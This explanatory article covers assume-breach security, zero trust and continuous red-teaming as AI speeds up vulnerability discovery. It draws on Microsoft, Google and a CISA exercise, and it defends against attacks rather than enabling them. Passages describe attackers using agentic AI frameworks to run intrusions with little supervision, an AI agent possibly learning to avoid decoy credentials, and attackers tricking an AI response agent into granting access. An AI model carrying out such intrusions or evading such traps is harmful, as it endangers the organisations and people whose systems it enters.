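# Assume-breach security and continuous red-teaming when AI finds software flaws quickly

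## Vulnerabilities, patches and what AI has changed

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit. An *exploit* is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's goal. Large programs nearly always contain vulnerabilities, and organisations have mostly coped by installing repairs, called *patches*, on a regular schedule.

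AI models now find vulnerabilities and write exploits much faster and more cheaply than human specialists did, which puts patching schedules under strain. This has made two defensive strategies more important. Assume-breach security means designing a system on the assumption that an intruder will get in. Continuous red-teaming means repeatedly attacking one's own systems to find flaws before somebody else does.

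### The life of a flaw

In an invented example, a volunteer programmer in 2019 adds support for an old file format to a free software library that makes preview images of uploaded documents. The new code reads a length from the file and copies that many bytes into memory without checking that they fit. An attacker can therefore build a file that overwrites neighbouring memory and, with enough skill, can use it to run their own instructions on the server. Nobody notices the flaw, and hundreds of products adopt the library, including the portal where a hospital's patients upload their referral letters.

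In February 2026 a security researcher reads the code, spots the missing check and writes privately to the library's maintainers. They keep her report under an embargo, an agreement to say nothing in public until a fix is ready. They also begin *remediation*, which means confirming, ranking and repairing the flaw, then testing and shipping the fix. On 3 March a maintainer adds the check to the public source code. On 10 March the project releases a new version, with an advisory and a CVE identifier (the catalogue number for a publicly known vulnerability). The portal's supplier builds the new library into its product, and the hospital installs the update on 7 April, in its monthly maintenance window.

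Until 3 March the flaw is a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. Someone who found it in 2023 could have used it against the hospital for three years, and prompt patching would not have helped. After 3 March it is an *n-day*, a vulnerability whose fix is public but not yet installed everywhere. The *patch gap*, the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and users running the fixed version, lasts 35 days for this hospital and never ends for a clinic that has forgotten it owns the server. The gap starts with the code change, not the release a week later, because anyone who compares the old and new code can see what the maintainer repaired.

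Flaws often pass through both phases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business, describes one such flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for corporate software. At least four groups probably exploited it as a zero-day in early 2025. SAP issued a patch in April, and Google's analysts then tracked six more groups exploiting it as an n-day.

### The older bargain

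Delaying an update by five weeks used to be a defensible risk. Updates sometimes break things, so administrators test them first and install them when an outage would do the least harm. Waiting can also be safer, because a new version may contain malicious code if someone has compromised the library's supply chain. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) acknowledges this conflict between patching quickly and waiting. The risk of waiting was lower when finding a serious flaw took scarce expertise and turning it into a reliable exploit took even more time. Few people who could do both would spend the effort on a hospital's upload form.

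Market prices give some idea of how scarce working exploits were. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite the broker Crowdfense, which in 2024 reportedly offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for ones in the Chrome browser. Those sums bought exclusive, reliable access to a hardened target, and owners used such expensive exploits sparingly. A file that merely crashes a program falls far short of that kind of access. Pesoli and colleagues stress that earlier automated tools, such as fuzzers (which bombard a program with malformed input), made crashes easier to produce without doing the same for working exploits.

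For six years running, exploits have been the most common way into the networks Mandiant investigates, and deSouza concedes that most organisations could not fix every known vulnerability even before AI increased the number.

### Which steps AI makes cheaper

Models cut the cost of reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it might fail, writing test cases, demonstrating impact, and drafting both the report and a candidate patch. They can do this across many programs in parallel. Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a defensive bug hunt into five parts: generating candidate reports, validating them, proving impact, packaging a repair, and the recipient's work of reviewing and shipping it. The cost per genuine finding is the total cost of generation and validation divided by the number of candidates that turn out to be real.

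Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model writes 1,000 candidate reports at $2 each, an engineer paid $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each one, and 100 are genuine. Generation costs $2,000 and checking costs $50,000, so each genuine finding costs $520. A free model would save $20 of that. If each repair then takes another ten hours of skilled work at the same rate, a finished fix costs $1,520. Cheaper models alone therefore reduce the total only slightly. A better *harness*, the software around an AI model that gives it tools, runs its tests and filters its findings, helps more because a candidate that arrives with a reproducible failure takes less time to check.

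Pesoli and colleagues conclude from this that the bottleneck moves from finding flaws to validating, patching and shipping. That seems right for defenders, but attackers have less to do. They don't have to write a patch or persuade a maintainer, and one working exploit may be enough. Pesoli and colleagues respond that cheap bug-finding does not directly lead to more break-ins, since attackers already have stolen passwords, known flaws and badly exposed systems, all of which can cost less than a new exploit. deSouza, who runs Google's security products business and has services to sell, expects attackers at every skill level to become able to develop exploits. The two positions differ mostly over how quickly attackers can turn a plausible bug into a reliable exploit.

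Under these conditions, a model might find the missing check behind the hospital's flaw soon after 2019, and several people with similar models might find it in the same month. The embargo is also harder to keep. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose own AI agents found an unreleased flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch was available. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that open-source embargoes, as projects now run them, cannot survive discovery at that speed. Once the fix is visible, a model can also help an attacker work backwards from it to an exploit, while the hospital's maintenance window is still on 7 April.

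It will also have more to install that day. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said on 3 November 2026 that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

### Assume breach and continuous red-teaming

To *assume breach* is to plan as if an intruder will get in or already has, so that the organisation can limit, notice and reverse the damage. The hospital's engineers would suppose that an intruder takes over the portal server the day before they patch it, and ask what the intruder would then have access to. *Segmentation*, dividing a network so that compromise of one part does not give access to the rest, should keep the portal away from the patient records. *Least privilege*, giving each user, program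 and credential only the access its task needs, should make any password on the server nearly useless elsewhere. Together they obstruct *lateral movement*, the intruder's progress from the first compromised machine or account to others. The hospital also has to detect the intruder. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time to discovery was 14 days, and some espionage malware stayed for nearly 400 days, far beyond the 90 days for which many organisations keep their logs. These measures don't repair the flaw or save the portal itself, but the strategy is appealing because it works the same way against a zero-day as against a flaw that the hospital should have patched last month.

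A *red team* consists of people or AI agents authorised to attack an organisation's systems as a real adversary would and report what they find. *Continuous red-teaming* repeats the exercise whenever the system, the threat or the available attacking models change, instead of at long fixed intervals. The last trigger is new. A portal whose code has not changed since January can pass a test in January and fail in June because a stronger model came out in between. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, says that periodic penetration tests measure resilience only against attackers working at human pace, and recommends automated testing alongside them. The obvious risk of continuous testing is a growing list of findings that nobody has time to fix.

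Red-teaming is easy to confuse with three neighbouring practices:

- **Vulnerability scanning** compares the software on a network with a catalogue of known flaws and bad settings. A scanner would report the hospital's library after 10 March. Before that date the catalogue has no entry for it.
- **Penetration testing** sets testers to work on an agreed target, perhaps the portal for two weeks, to find weaknesses and prove that an attacker could exploit them. A good tester might discover the missing check.
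- **Automated breach simulation** replays known attack techniques to see whether the defences block them or raise an alarm. It exercises the alarms well and seldom turns up anything new.

A red team starts from an adversary's goal, such as reaching the patient records, and takes whatever route works, often without warning the staff who watch the network. It may never touch the portal if it can persuade a helpdesk clerk to reset a password over the phone. This tests whether staff notice and respond to an attack, which a list of flaws cannot show, but it may leave most of the system's vulnerabilities undiscovered. In practice, red teaming overlaps with other kinds of security testing, especially when one AI agent scans for flaws, exploits them and moves through a network in a single run.

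### How intruders get in

The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. In the 2026 edition, which covers more than 22,000 breaches, exploited vulnerabilities made up 31% of known initial access vectors (the ways intruders first got in), CyberScoop reported. Credential abuse, chiefly the use of stolen passwords, made up 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). This was the first time in the report's 19-year history that credentials did not rank first. Mandiant's figures, from its own investigations, are close to Verizon's. The 2025 editions' figures in the table come from Pesoli and colleagues.

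| Report | Exploited vulnerabilities | Stolen or abused credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2025 edition | 20% | 22% |
| Verizon, 2026 edition | 31% | 13% |
| Mandiant, 2025 edition | 33% | 16% |
| Mandiant, 2026 edition | 32% | 9% |

The two companies report roughly the same level of exploitation, but Verizon recorded a jump and Mandiant a slight dip. Changed categories account for some of the movement in the credentials figures. Security Point Break (2026) notes that part of Verizon's decline came after the company began using a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker tricks someone with an invented story. Mandiant's percentages cover only cases where investigators could identify how the intruder got in. Mandiant also has a separate category for intruders who used a foothold that another group had established. These cases make up 10% of the total, and the original entry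 may well have been through a stolen password or an exploit.

These figures are not evidence about AI either. Verizon's data run from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and Mandiant's cover calendar year 2025, so both end well before the attacks that prompted the warnings of late 2026. Verizon's researchers blame the rise more on organisations falling behind with patches than on AI-assisted exploitation, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), though they expect new models to make the problem worse. Mandiant also declined to call 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

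Figures for "time to exploit" need even more care. In Mandiant's announcement of its *M-Trends 2026* report, Kutscher (2026) gives an estimated mean of −7 days and infers that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists. This figure counts from the day the maker releases the patch, so earlier exploitation is negative. Kutscher does not set out the calculation, and a few very early exploits can make such a mean negative even when most exploitation follows the patch. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is −7 days. The sample also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited and exploitation that nobody noticed. Other figures count from public disclosure, which may fall on a different day, so numbers from different vendors may not be comparable.

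A negative figure is also weak support for patching faster, the advice vendors usually attach to it, because no one can install a patch that does not exist yet. To the extent that zero-days drive the figure, it supports segmentation and monitoring instead.

Criminal groups often specialise, with one breaking in and another stealing data or encrypting it for ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which leaves defenders less time to respond. Kutscher attributes the drop to closer cooperation, with the first group increasingly installing the second group's tools during the break-in. Attackers had automated a good deal of their work before AI agents arrived.

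### The warnings of late 2026

When Horne spoke on 3 November, experts had seen the surge in vulnerabilities found and fixed but no matching rise in exploitation. But on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were using agentic frameworks, originally built for red teams, that let a model plan and carry out an intrusion with little supervision. They combined these with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, or with illicitly resold access to commercial models.

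Artex was the framework that worried officials most. The FBI had issued an alert about it on 13 November, which JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted. Attackers had used it since at least August, and some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. One set of attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Artex's developer took down the original code in October, but copies and a commercial version stayed in circulation. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control consoles exposed on the public internet. The FBI thought there were probably many more installations behind firewalls or in private networks.

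The FBI's warning of 5 December described AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that "super intelligence", the phrase used throughout the warning, is simply the term a Trump administration executive order prescribes for artificial intelligence. The bureau named no victims or culprits. It said the attacks quickly chain together several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. A hospital that repairs only the flaws with the highest severity scores would leave such a chain intact. The FBI therefore advises organisations to fix any weakness on a path to critical systems, and to let software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing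 the decision afterwards.

Much of the support for a calmer view comes from the NCSC itself. In its statement of 24 November, the agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks gave attackers speed, persistence and low running costs, but they were also noisy and so fairly easy to detect. On this view, an organisation that keeps an inventory of its systems, patches them and protects its credentials has little reason to rebuild its defences around AI.

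This is probably correct as a description of the autumn's attacks, and it fits Horne's earlier remark, since attackers who use forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces don't need newly discovered flaws. It is weaker as a forecast. The agency can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, so conspicuous ones are overrepresented, and it warned that future frameworks might prioritise stealth. Good practice also has to be applied everywhere once attackers can search exhaustively. The NCSC itself says that a key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. In early December the agency published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

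## Microsoft's cloud red team: planning for an intruder already inside

Microsoft dates its assume-breach strategy to 2009 in a post about its Azure cloud service. The company made the change after seeing many other organisations suffer break-ins despite everything they did to prevent them, not because of an intrusion into its own cloud. Microsoft staff explain in *Red vs. Blue*, a feature on the programme, that the victims often did not know about the break-ins for several months.

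John Walton, a security manager for Office 365, Microsoft's online office software, found that his budget had the same bias. He told a conference in Sydney that most of the money was going to prevention, according to iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*. His staff began with tabletop exercises, in which people from across the business talk through an imagined attack. Then they set up one team to attack the infrastructure and another to defend it.

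Microsoft said most customers were unaware of the practice, so it published a white paper about it in November 2014. When the company updated the paper, Shinder (2016) suggested in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper* that customers might also put more resources into detecting and responding to breaches of their most valuable assets.

### Attacking the live service

Azure and Microsoft 365 each have a full-time red team of attackers and a full-time *blue team* of defenders. The red teams attack the live systems that customers use, without warning the engineers who run them. A copy would be safer to attack, but it may lack the forgotten account or hurried configuration change that lets a real intruder in. The red teams also try to break tenant isolation, the boundary between cloud customers. A central red team works across products, and one of its members said on The CyberWire's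 *The BlueHat Podcast 7.24.24* (2024) that the connections between Azure, the identity service and Office are good places to look for new problems.

The blue team has to find evidence of the intruder, work out how far the intrusion has spread, contain it and restore the service. It does not know whether the intruder is a criminal or a colleague on the red team, so it treats every intrusion as real until it can prove otherwise. Matt Swann, who led the Office 365 blue team, built statistical models of what accounts and servers normally do and investigated activity that did not fit them.

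Under Microsoft's rules of engagement, the red team never targets customers' data, applications or tenants, and it must not interrupt the service or weaken existing protections. To show what it could have stolen, it takes Microsoft's own data and fake data that has been planted. Walton pointed out that the red team's members are themselves a risk, so the company checks their backgrounds and records everything they do. These rules are sensible, but customers cannot learn from the exercises whether their own settings would survive an attack.

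Microsoft measures how long its red team takes to compromise a first asset and then to reach full compromise, which might mean gaining administrator rights over the whole network. Walton's group called its version "mean time to pwnage", after hacker slang for taking control. The blue team tries to reduce the mean time to detection and the mean time to recovery. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* argues for similar measures (detection, containment and eviction) over counting the bugs a red team finds, since other teams already look for bugs.

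Averages like these can make defenders look better than they are, because they leave out intrusions that nobody detected. If defenders find one intrusion after an hour, another after three hours and never find a third, the mean time to detection is still two hours. The share of undetected intrusions should therefore be reported with the mean. Walton's red team deliberately triggers a response if it stays hidden for too long, so that the blue team gets some practice. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) reported that one organisation with mature defences never detected its red team, even when the team tried to trigger a response.

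After each exercise the two teams tell each other everything. Walton's first priority was to close the gaps between what the attackers had done and what the defenders had seen. The red team tries the same flaws again in the next simulation to check the repairs, according to Microsoft's *Explore attack simulation and penetration testing*. In 2016 Azure added a "Green Team" to remove whole classes of problem. One such class was passwords and keys that developers had left in source code, which red teams regularly found and used. The Green Team helped clean up existing cases and wrote a library that lets a program prove its identity without the developer handling a password.

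### BeyondCorp and zero trust

Google adopted assume-breach security after an intrusion of its own. In late 2009, attackers stole some of its intellectual property in a campaign known as Operation Aurora, which Google attributed to China. They hit more than 30 companies and used a zero-day in Internet Explorer, according to CIO Dive, so prompt patching would not have kept them out. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, described corporate security of that period as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". Anyone who got past the outer defenses had wide access inside.

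Google's answer was BeyondCorp, a redesign of how its employees reach internal applications. Ward and Beyer (2014) announced in *BeyondCorp* that the company was removing its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet, so that users would no longer be trusted more for being in a Google office.

*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes its replacement. When an employee opens a billing system on a laptop, for example, the request goes to a gateway, which consults a central access-control service. That service checks the employee's credentials and compares the laptop's trust tier with the minimum tier for billing. Another program updates the tier as the laptop's condition changes. A laptop that lacks minor patches drops to a middle tier and loses access to some applications. One that lacks a critical patch may be able to reach only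 the services that repair it, and a stolen laptop can reach nothing.

*Zero trust* is the general name for this approach. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) wrote the standard description, *Zero Trust Architecture*, for NIST, the US standards institute. They assume that an attacker is already present and that a company's own network deserves no more trust than anyone else's. They use the analogy of an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint can move around the boarding area. Zero trust moves the checkpoints as close as possible to each thing worth protecting. Software evaluates each request separately, grants the least access the task needs, and does not treat approval for one resource as approval for another.

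Walker credits BeyondCorp with pioneering zero trust, but Rose and colleagues trace the idea to earlier US military work and to the Jericho Forum, which was publicising it in 2004. They credit the name to John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester.

Rose and colleagues also note that zero trust does not fully extend to the public, because an organisation cannot dictate the state of a stranger's computer. The hospital in the earlier example cannot inspect every patient's laptop before accepting a referral letter. Zero trust would therefore do little to protect the flawed upload form. It helps by restricting what the portal server can do once somebody has taken it over.

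### What each measure obstructs

A typical intruder gets onto one machine, looks around, collects credentials, moves to other machines, and then steals or destroys something. Each of the usual assume-breach measures makes part of that sequence harder.

**An inventory** makes entry harder because it helps defenders find forgotten machines, which nobody patches. While preparing its migration, Google found services still running that it had supposedly shut down. But inventories are hard to keep accurate. Google's inventory combines more than 15 sources and takes in about three million changes a day, and swapping a part between two computers can still muddle their records.

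**Segmentation** makes lateral movement harder. The hospital might let its portal send letters to the records system over one narrow connection and block every other route. The permitted connection is still a risk, because the software that receives the letters may have a flaw of its own.

**Least privilege** reduces what an intruder gains from each stolen account, but it cannot protect whatever that account legitimately uses. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee, whose stolen login and computer may still give an intruder access to the employee database. Administrator accounts deserve the most care because they give access to nearly everything. Microsoft's *The world of security defenders verses attackers, hackers and lions* recommends keeping the most powerful administrator groups empty and adding people only for as long as a task takes.

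**Short-lived credentials** make stolen keys harder to reuse. A key that expires in an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old file a month later, but the expiry protects much less against an automated intruder who uses the key within seconds or controls a machine that can request a new one. Google shortens credential lifetimes as a device's trust tier rises, so the most sensitive access expires soonest.

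**Logs an intruder cannot alter** make it harder for the intruder to hide. Each machine sends its records straight to a separate system, where the machine's own administrators cannot delete them. Criminals do try to remove the evidence, and one group used AI-generated scripts to do so in 2025. Microsoft keeps security audit logs for its identity infrastructure for two years, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). That would cover even the espionage malware that Mandiant found had stayed in place for nearly 400 days. The logs also need protection, because an intruder could use them to learn how the network is laid out.

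**Decoy credentials** are passwords or keys left where an intruder would search. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so any attempt is a strong sign of trouble, and false alarms are few. Microsoft's empty administrator groups can work similarly if an alarm sounds whenever someone tries to use those rights outside an approved change. An AI agent that tries every key it finds would probably trigger a decoy early, although a more cautious agent might learn to avoid suspiciously convenient keys.

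**Rehearsed isolation** stops a detected intruder from moving further. The defenders disconnect the affected machines and cancel any credentials the intruder could have copied from them, because a copied password still works elsewhere. Walton warned that attackers notice when a response begins and may plant more backdoors or leave and return later. Defenders therefore have reason to find every foothold before acting, but waiting gives a fast intruder more time. In eSecurity Planet's *Inside Microsoft’s Real-Time War Against Cybersecurity Threats*, Aarti Borkar, who heads incident response at Microsoft, advises organisations to settle such decisions before a crisis.

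**Clean backups** limit the damage from destruction and ransom demands. They have to be out of reach of the network's ordinary administrator accounts, or the intruder can delete them. They also have to predate the intrusion. Mandiant's median time to discovery was 14 days, so last night's backup may well include the intruder's backdoor. A restored server still has the original vulnerability until somebody patches it, and backups can't make stolen records secret again.

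### Twenty minutes or three hours

How much these measures help depends on timing. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) defines *breakout time* as the time between an intruder's initial access and lateral movement onto another system. In the February 2026 announcement of its *Global Threat Report*, CrowdStrike put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The 2024 average was 48 minutes, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed, which equals a 40% drop in breakout time.

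The figure comes from a company that sells detection and response, and it covers only intrusions the company observed. By definition it leaves out any intruder who never got beyond the first machine. It also measures something different from Mandiant's 22 seconds, which is the time one criminal group takes to hand access to another.

Every number in this example is invented except the 29-minute average. An intruder takes over the hospital's portal server at minute 0, reaches a second machine at minute 29, and then takes another every 15 minutes. On a *flat* network, one without internal barriers, the intruder soon takes the patient records server. On a segmented network, the portal shares its segment with only two other machines, and breaking through to the records takes four hours.

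| Time to detect and isolate | Flat network | Segmented network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Portal server | Portal server |
| 3 hours | 12 machines, including patient records | 3 machines, without patient records |

If the hospital responds in 20 minutes, it loses one server. It has to rebuild that server, cancel its credentials and assume that the intruder has copied every letter on it. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike saw, data began leaving within four minutes, so even a quick response may come too late to prevent theft from the first machine. The hospital could expose fewer letters by moving each one off the portal as soon as it arrives.

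With a three-hour response on the flat network, the intruder has 151 minutes to spread and takes over 11 more machines. The hospital then has a major data breach and perhaps no working systems. With segmentation, the same slow response avoids a disaster, because the defenders act an hour before the intruder can get through the barrier, even if the intruder starts on it at minute 0.

In general, the defenders protect an asset if they can detect and isolate the intruder before the intruder reaches it. They can respond faster or slow the intruder down. Slowing the intruder is the safer choice when breakout times vary as widely as those CrowdStrike reports. If the intruder leaves the portal after 27 seconds and the defenders take 20 minutes to respond, they lose three machines on the flat network, possibly including the records server. On the segmented network, the records are still safe.

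The illustration favors defenders by assuming that the intruder takes machines one at a time, when AI agents can work in parallel. If they used each captured machine to capture another every 15 minutes, the number captured would double each time and pass 2,000 within three hours, by which point a hospital on a flat network would have lost all its machines.

### Objections

Few organisations can afford what Microsoft does. A hospital with three security staff cannot run full-time attack and defence teams. Osborn and colleagues maintain that other organisations can adopt BeyondCorp's principles, but their evidence comes from Google, which could write its own inventory system. Smaller organisations can start with the cheap measures. Walton's programme started with people talking through an attack, and planting a decoy password costs almost nothing. Microsoft also uses a tool that repeats predefined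 attacks automatically, which extends its testing without more staff. Organisations can also spend money preparing for the wrong attacker. A Microsoft red-teamer said on The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast 6.25.25* (2025) that some companies had trained for the equivalent of a heavyweight boxer and then lost to street fighters such as fraudsters. The hospital would probably do better to separate its backups and practise cancelling credentials before it hires a red team.

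Disruption is a more serious problem, because stricter access rules can keep out people who need to work. Osborn and colleagues acknowledge that mismatched records for a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications. Google therefore simulated its new rules on real traffic before enforcing them, and at first applied the new system only to untrusted devices, with a policy that copied the old one. In *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, Google credits its success to splitting the migration into small pieces and concentrating on users' experience. Google's experience is good evidence that a careful migration can work, though it also suggests that the migration is slow.

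Some old systems cannot take part. A hospital scanner may run software that its maker no longer updates, and it may need to exchange data with systems across the hospital. Walker advises replacing such technology, which is little help to a hospital that cannot buy a new scanner for years. Google's approach is more practical. It gave awkward services exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date, and sent older kinds of traffic through gateways that still applied the access rules. Rose and colleagues likewise expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and older perimeter defences. But an exhaustive AI search could find any route that an exception leaves open, so the hospital should closely watch the connections it permits the scanner to make.

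The hardest objection to answer is that defensive software has flaws too. CrowdStrike found that 40% of the vulnerabilities China-linked groups exploited in 2025 were in internet-facing edge devices, which include the firewalls and remote-access gateways meant to keep intruders out. Zero trust adds another attractive target, the software that approves every request. An intruder who controls it can approve their own access, and an outage can stop the whole organisation from working. Rose and colleagues recommend running this software in several places and auditing every configuration change, but they concede that this reduces the risk of disruption without eliminating it. Buying many security products and giving them all administrator rights may make an organisation easier to attack, so the assume-breach principle has to cover these products too. Each should have as few privileges as possible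 and send its logs somewhere it cannot alter them.

### How much of the response to automate

Walton wanted recovery to be automated and to take "hours, days at most". That was ambitious when breaches often lasted for months, but it is too slow to contain an intruder who moves on in half an hour. Calling an engineer at night could easily use up the 29 minutes, which is a good reason to follow the advice in the FBI's 5 December warning to let software act first and have staff review afterwards.

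Parts of this are well established. BeyondCorp was already moving untrustworthy devices to a quarantine network in 2016, and changes in a device's status typically reached the gateways in less than a second. The danger is a false alarm. Automatic isolation is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the expected cost of cutting off an innocent machine. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that immediate action prevents and *C* the cost of a mistaken isolation, software should act when

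*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that acting at once prevents a loss of $100,000. Isolating a nurse's laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost time, so software should act if the alarm has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. Shutting down the patient records system by mistake costs $400,000 in cancelled treatment, which raises the threshold to 80%. If an alarm has a 5% chance of being real, software should therefore isolate the laptop automatically but wake a person about the records system. Software can also take intermediate steps, such as blocking the portal's outgoing connections while still letting it accept letters.

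This calculation treats alarms as independent, but they often aren't. One bad update to a detection program could isolate every laptop in the hospital at once, and an intruder could deliberately set off alarms so that the automatic isolation disrupts the hospital. Limiting how many machines software may isolate without human approval would limit the damage in both cases. Google first tests changes to its trust rules on a small percentage of devices. If everyone loses access, a few trusted staff can restore an earlier state by replaying a log of past changes.

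Giving the job to an AI agent adds another risk. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick such an agent into granting access, or steal its credentials, which may have weaker protection than a human administrator's. An agent that can only remove access is much safer than one that can also restore it, because an attacker who fools it can at worst cause an outage, not open the network. Software can therefore reasonably isolate machines on its own, as long as a person decides when to let them back in.

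## A US government red team inside a federal agency

In early 2023, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) broke into the network of a large US federal agency. The agency's defenders had no warning, unlike Microsoft's blue teams, who know that colleagues may attack them at any time. US law allows CISA to hunt for threats and vulnerabilities in a federal agency's systems without asking the agency. During the attack, CISA communicated only with "trusted agents", staff who knew about the exercise and kept it from the defenders.

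In July 2024, CISA published advisory AA24-193A, an account of a red-team exercise at an unnamed federal agency. CISA calls this kind of exercise SILENTSHIELD. Its red team spent five months imitating hackers working for a foreign government, then three months helping the defenders work out what they had missed. Humans carried out the exercise, before AI agents were capable of such an intrusion.

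### Two ways in

The red team first got in through a web server with a known vulnerability in its Oracle software. A patch existed, but the agency hadn't installed it in three months. The red team promptly told the trusted agents about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to patch it. By then, a popular free hacking toolkit probably included a working exploit, so attackers with little skill could have used the same route.

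Faster patching would have prevented this entry, but a late patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. CISA says a thorough investigation of the affected servers would have found evidence of the break-in, but the agency did not carry one out.

The server was part of a group of machines running Solaris, an operating system for large servers. The red team found old backup files on it that any user could read. One contained a scrambled administrator password that was weak enough to recover with a list of common passwords. The password worked on much of the group because the servers had nearly identical accounts. It had been changed on some servers, so the team captured another one from the account that the agency's vulnerability scanner used to log in to each machine. This second password gave the team control of every Solaris server.

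The team could not get from there into the agency's Windows network because it had no working passwords for that network. CISA thought a patient attacker would probably have found some. The team instead sent phishing emails to employees who regularly dealt with the public, to trick them into opening a harmful attachment or link. One employee did, which gave the team access to a Windows workstation.

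Patching would not have stopped the team's next steps. A former employee had left a file of unencrypted passwords in an open shared folder. Two of the accounts in it had wide administrative rights, and nobody had changed their passwords for more than eight years. The team used these accounts to reach a server where the most powerful administrators sometimes logged in, hijacked one administrator's session, and obtained the credentials for the entire *domain*, the set of Windows computers and accounts under one central login system. Least privilege would have made the old passwords much less useful. Segmentation was weak. Almost any machine could connect to almost any other, and the most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection.

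The agency's network also had trust relationships with the networks of several other federal organisations. The team went through one partner's network to reach a second, where it cracked the weak password of a privileged account and took over a machine. CISA notes that regular audits rarely test such routes, partly because the routes cross legal and ownership boundaries. An organisation that assumes breach therefore has to assume that its partners are breached too.

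### Five months unnoticed

CISA says its red team remained undetected throughout the first phase, but people and software at the agency noticed parts of the intrusion, and nobody put the evidence together. Security software quarantined several of the team's tools, including the one in the phishing email. Defenders did not reliably act on these alerts because reviewing them was not always part of their daily work. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange activity on the Solaris servers, but the security operations centre, whose staff watch the network for attacks, did not know about it. The red team saw the administrators searching and reinstalled its tools elsewhere. Forensic staff wrote a report on the first break-in, but it covered only the vulnerable servers and missed the spread to others.

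Poor logs made that harder. The agency kept many of them for only 60 to 90 days, so records of the break-in could expire while the intruder was still there. Defenders did not monitor the internet addresses their machines were looking up, because they believed their parent organisation was. A bug in one of the red team's programs generated 8 gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag the traffic as unusual.

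The defenders also trusted evidence that the intruder could alter. The red team had changed the dates on its files, so analysts misjudged when the breach began. Staff recorded network traffic on the compromised machines, where the red team could watch, and discussed their investigations through compromised accounts. Separate logs and a separate way to communicate would have helped.

Another weakness was the agency's reliance on known signatures, such as the file names and internet addresses associated with particular hacking tools. After finding one of the red team's programs, defenders wrote rules that caught several similar ones but none from the six other toolkits the team was using. The defenders were used to catching the agency's internal red teams, which relied on specific methods. Continuous red-teaming by the same attackers may mostly teach defenders to recognise those attackers.

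The agency would have taken at least five months to detect the team, because the period ended only when CISA told the security operations centre about the intrusion. After reaching its main goals, the team had imitated less sophisticated attackers to get the defenders' attention, but the agency still did not appear to be investigating.

### Attackers and defenders together

In the joint phase, the red team held weekly discussions with the agency's security staff, system administrators and senior technical staff. The team did not tell them which machines it had compromised or what its files were called. With that information, the agency could have cleaned up quickly, but its defenders would have learned little about finding the next intruder.

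The red team suggested ways to detect behaviour instead of particular tools. For example, a rule that looks for any unexpected new Windows service can catch an intruder who avoids the program commonly used to install one. The two sides also worked out why existing rules had failed. Some exceptions were far too broad, and the rules were in a folder that every user could read, so the red team had known where to hide its files. Separating the red team's activity from other activity could also have exposed a real intruder.

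The agency changed a good deal:

- It removed more than 30% of its *service accounts*, which programs use to log in, and had changed over 85% of the passwords on such accounts by the time CISA reported on its progress.
- It introduced checks to detect and stop servers making unusual connections to the internet.
- It rebuilt whole clusters of servers from scratch after finding problems it could not repair.
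- On the Solaris machines, it replaced passwords, deleted unnecessary accounts and tightened permissions.

Work on the system that managed employees' identities and access was less advanced. The agency was still considering how to improve it.

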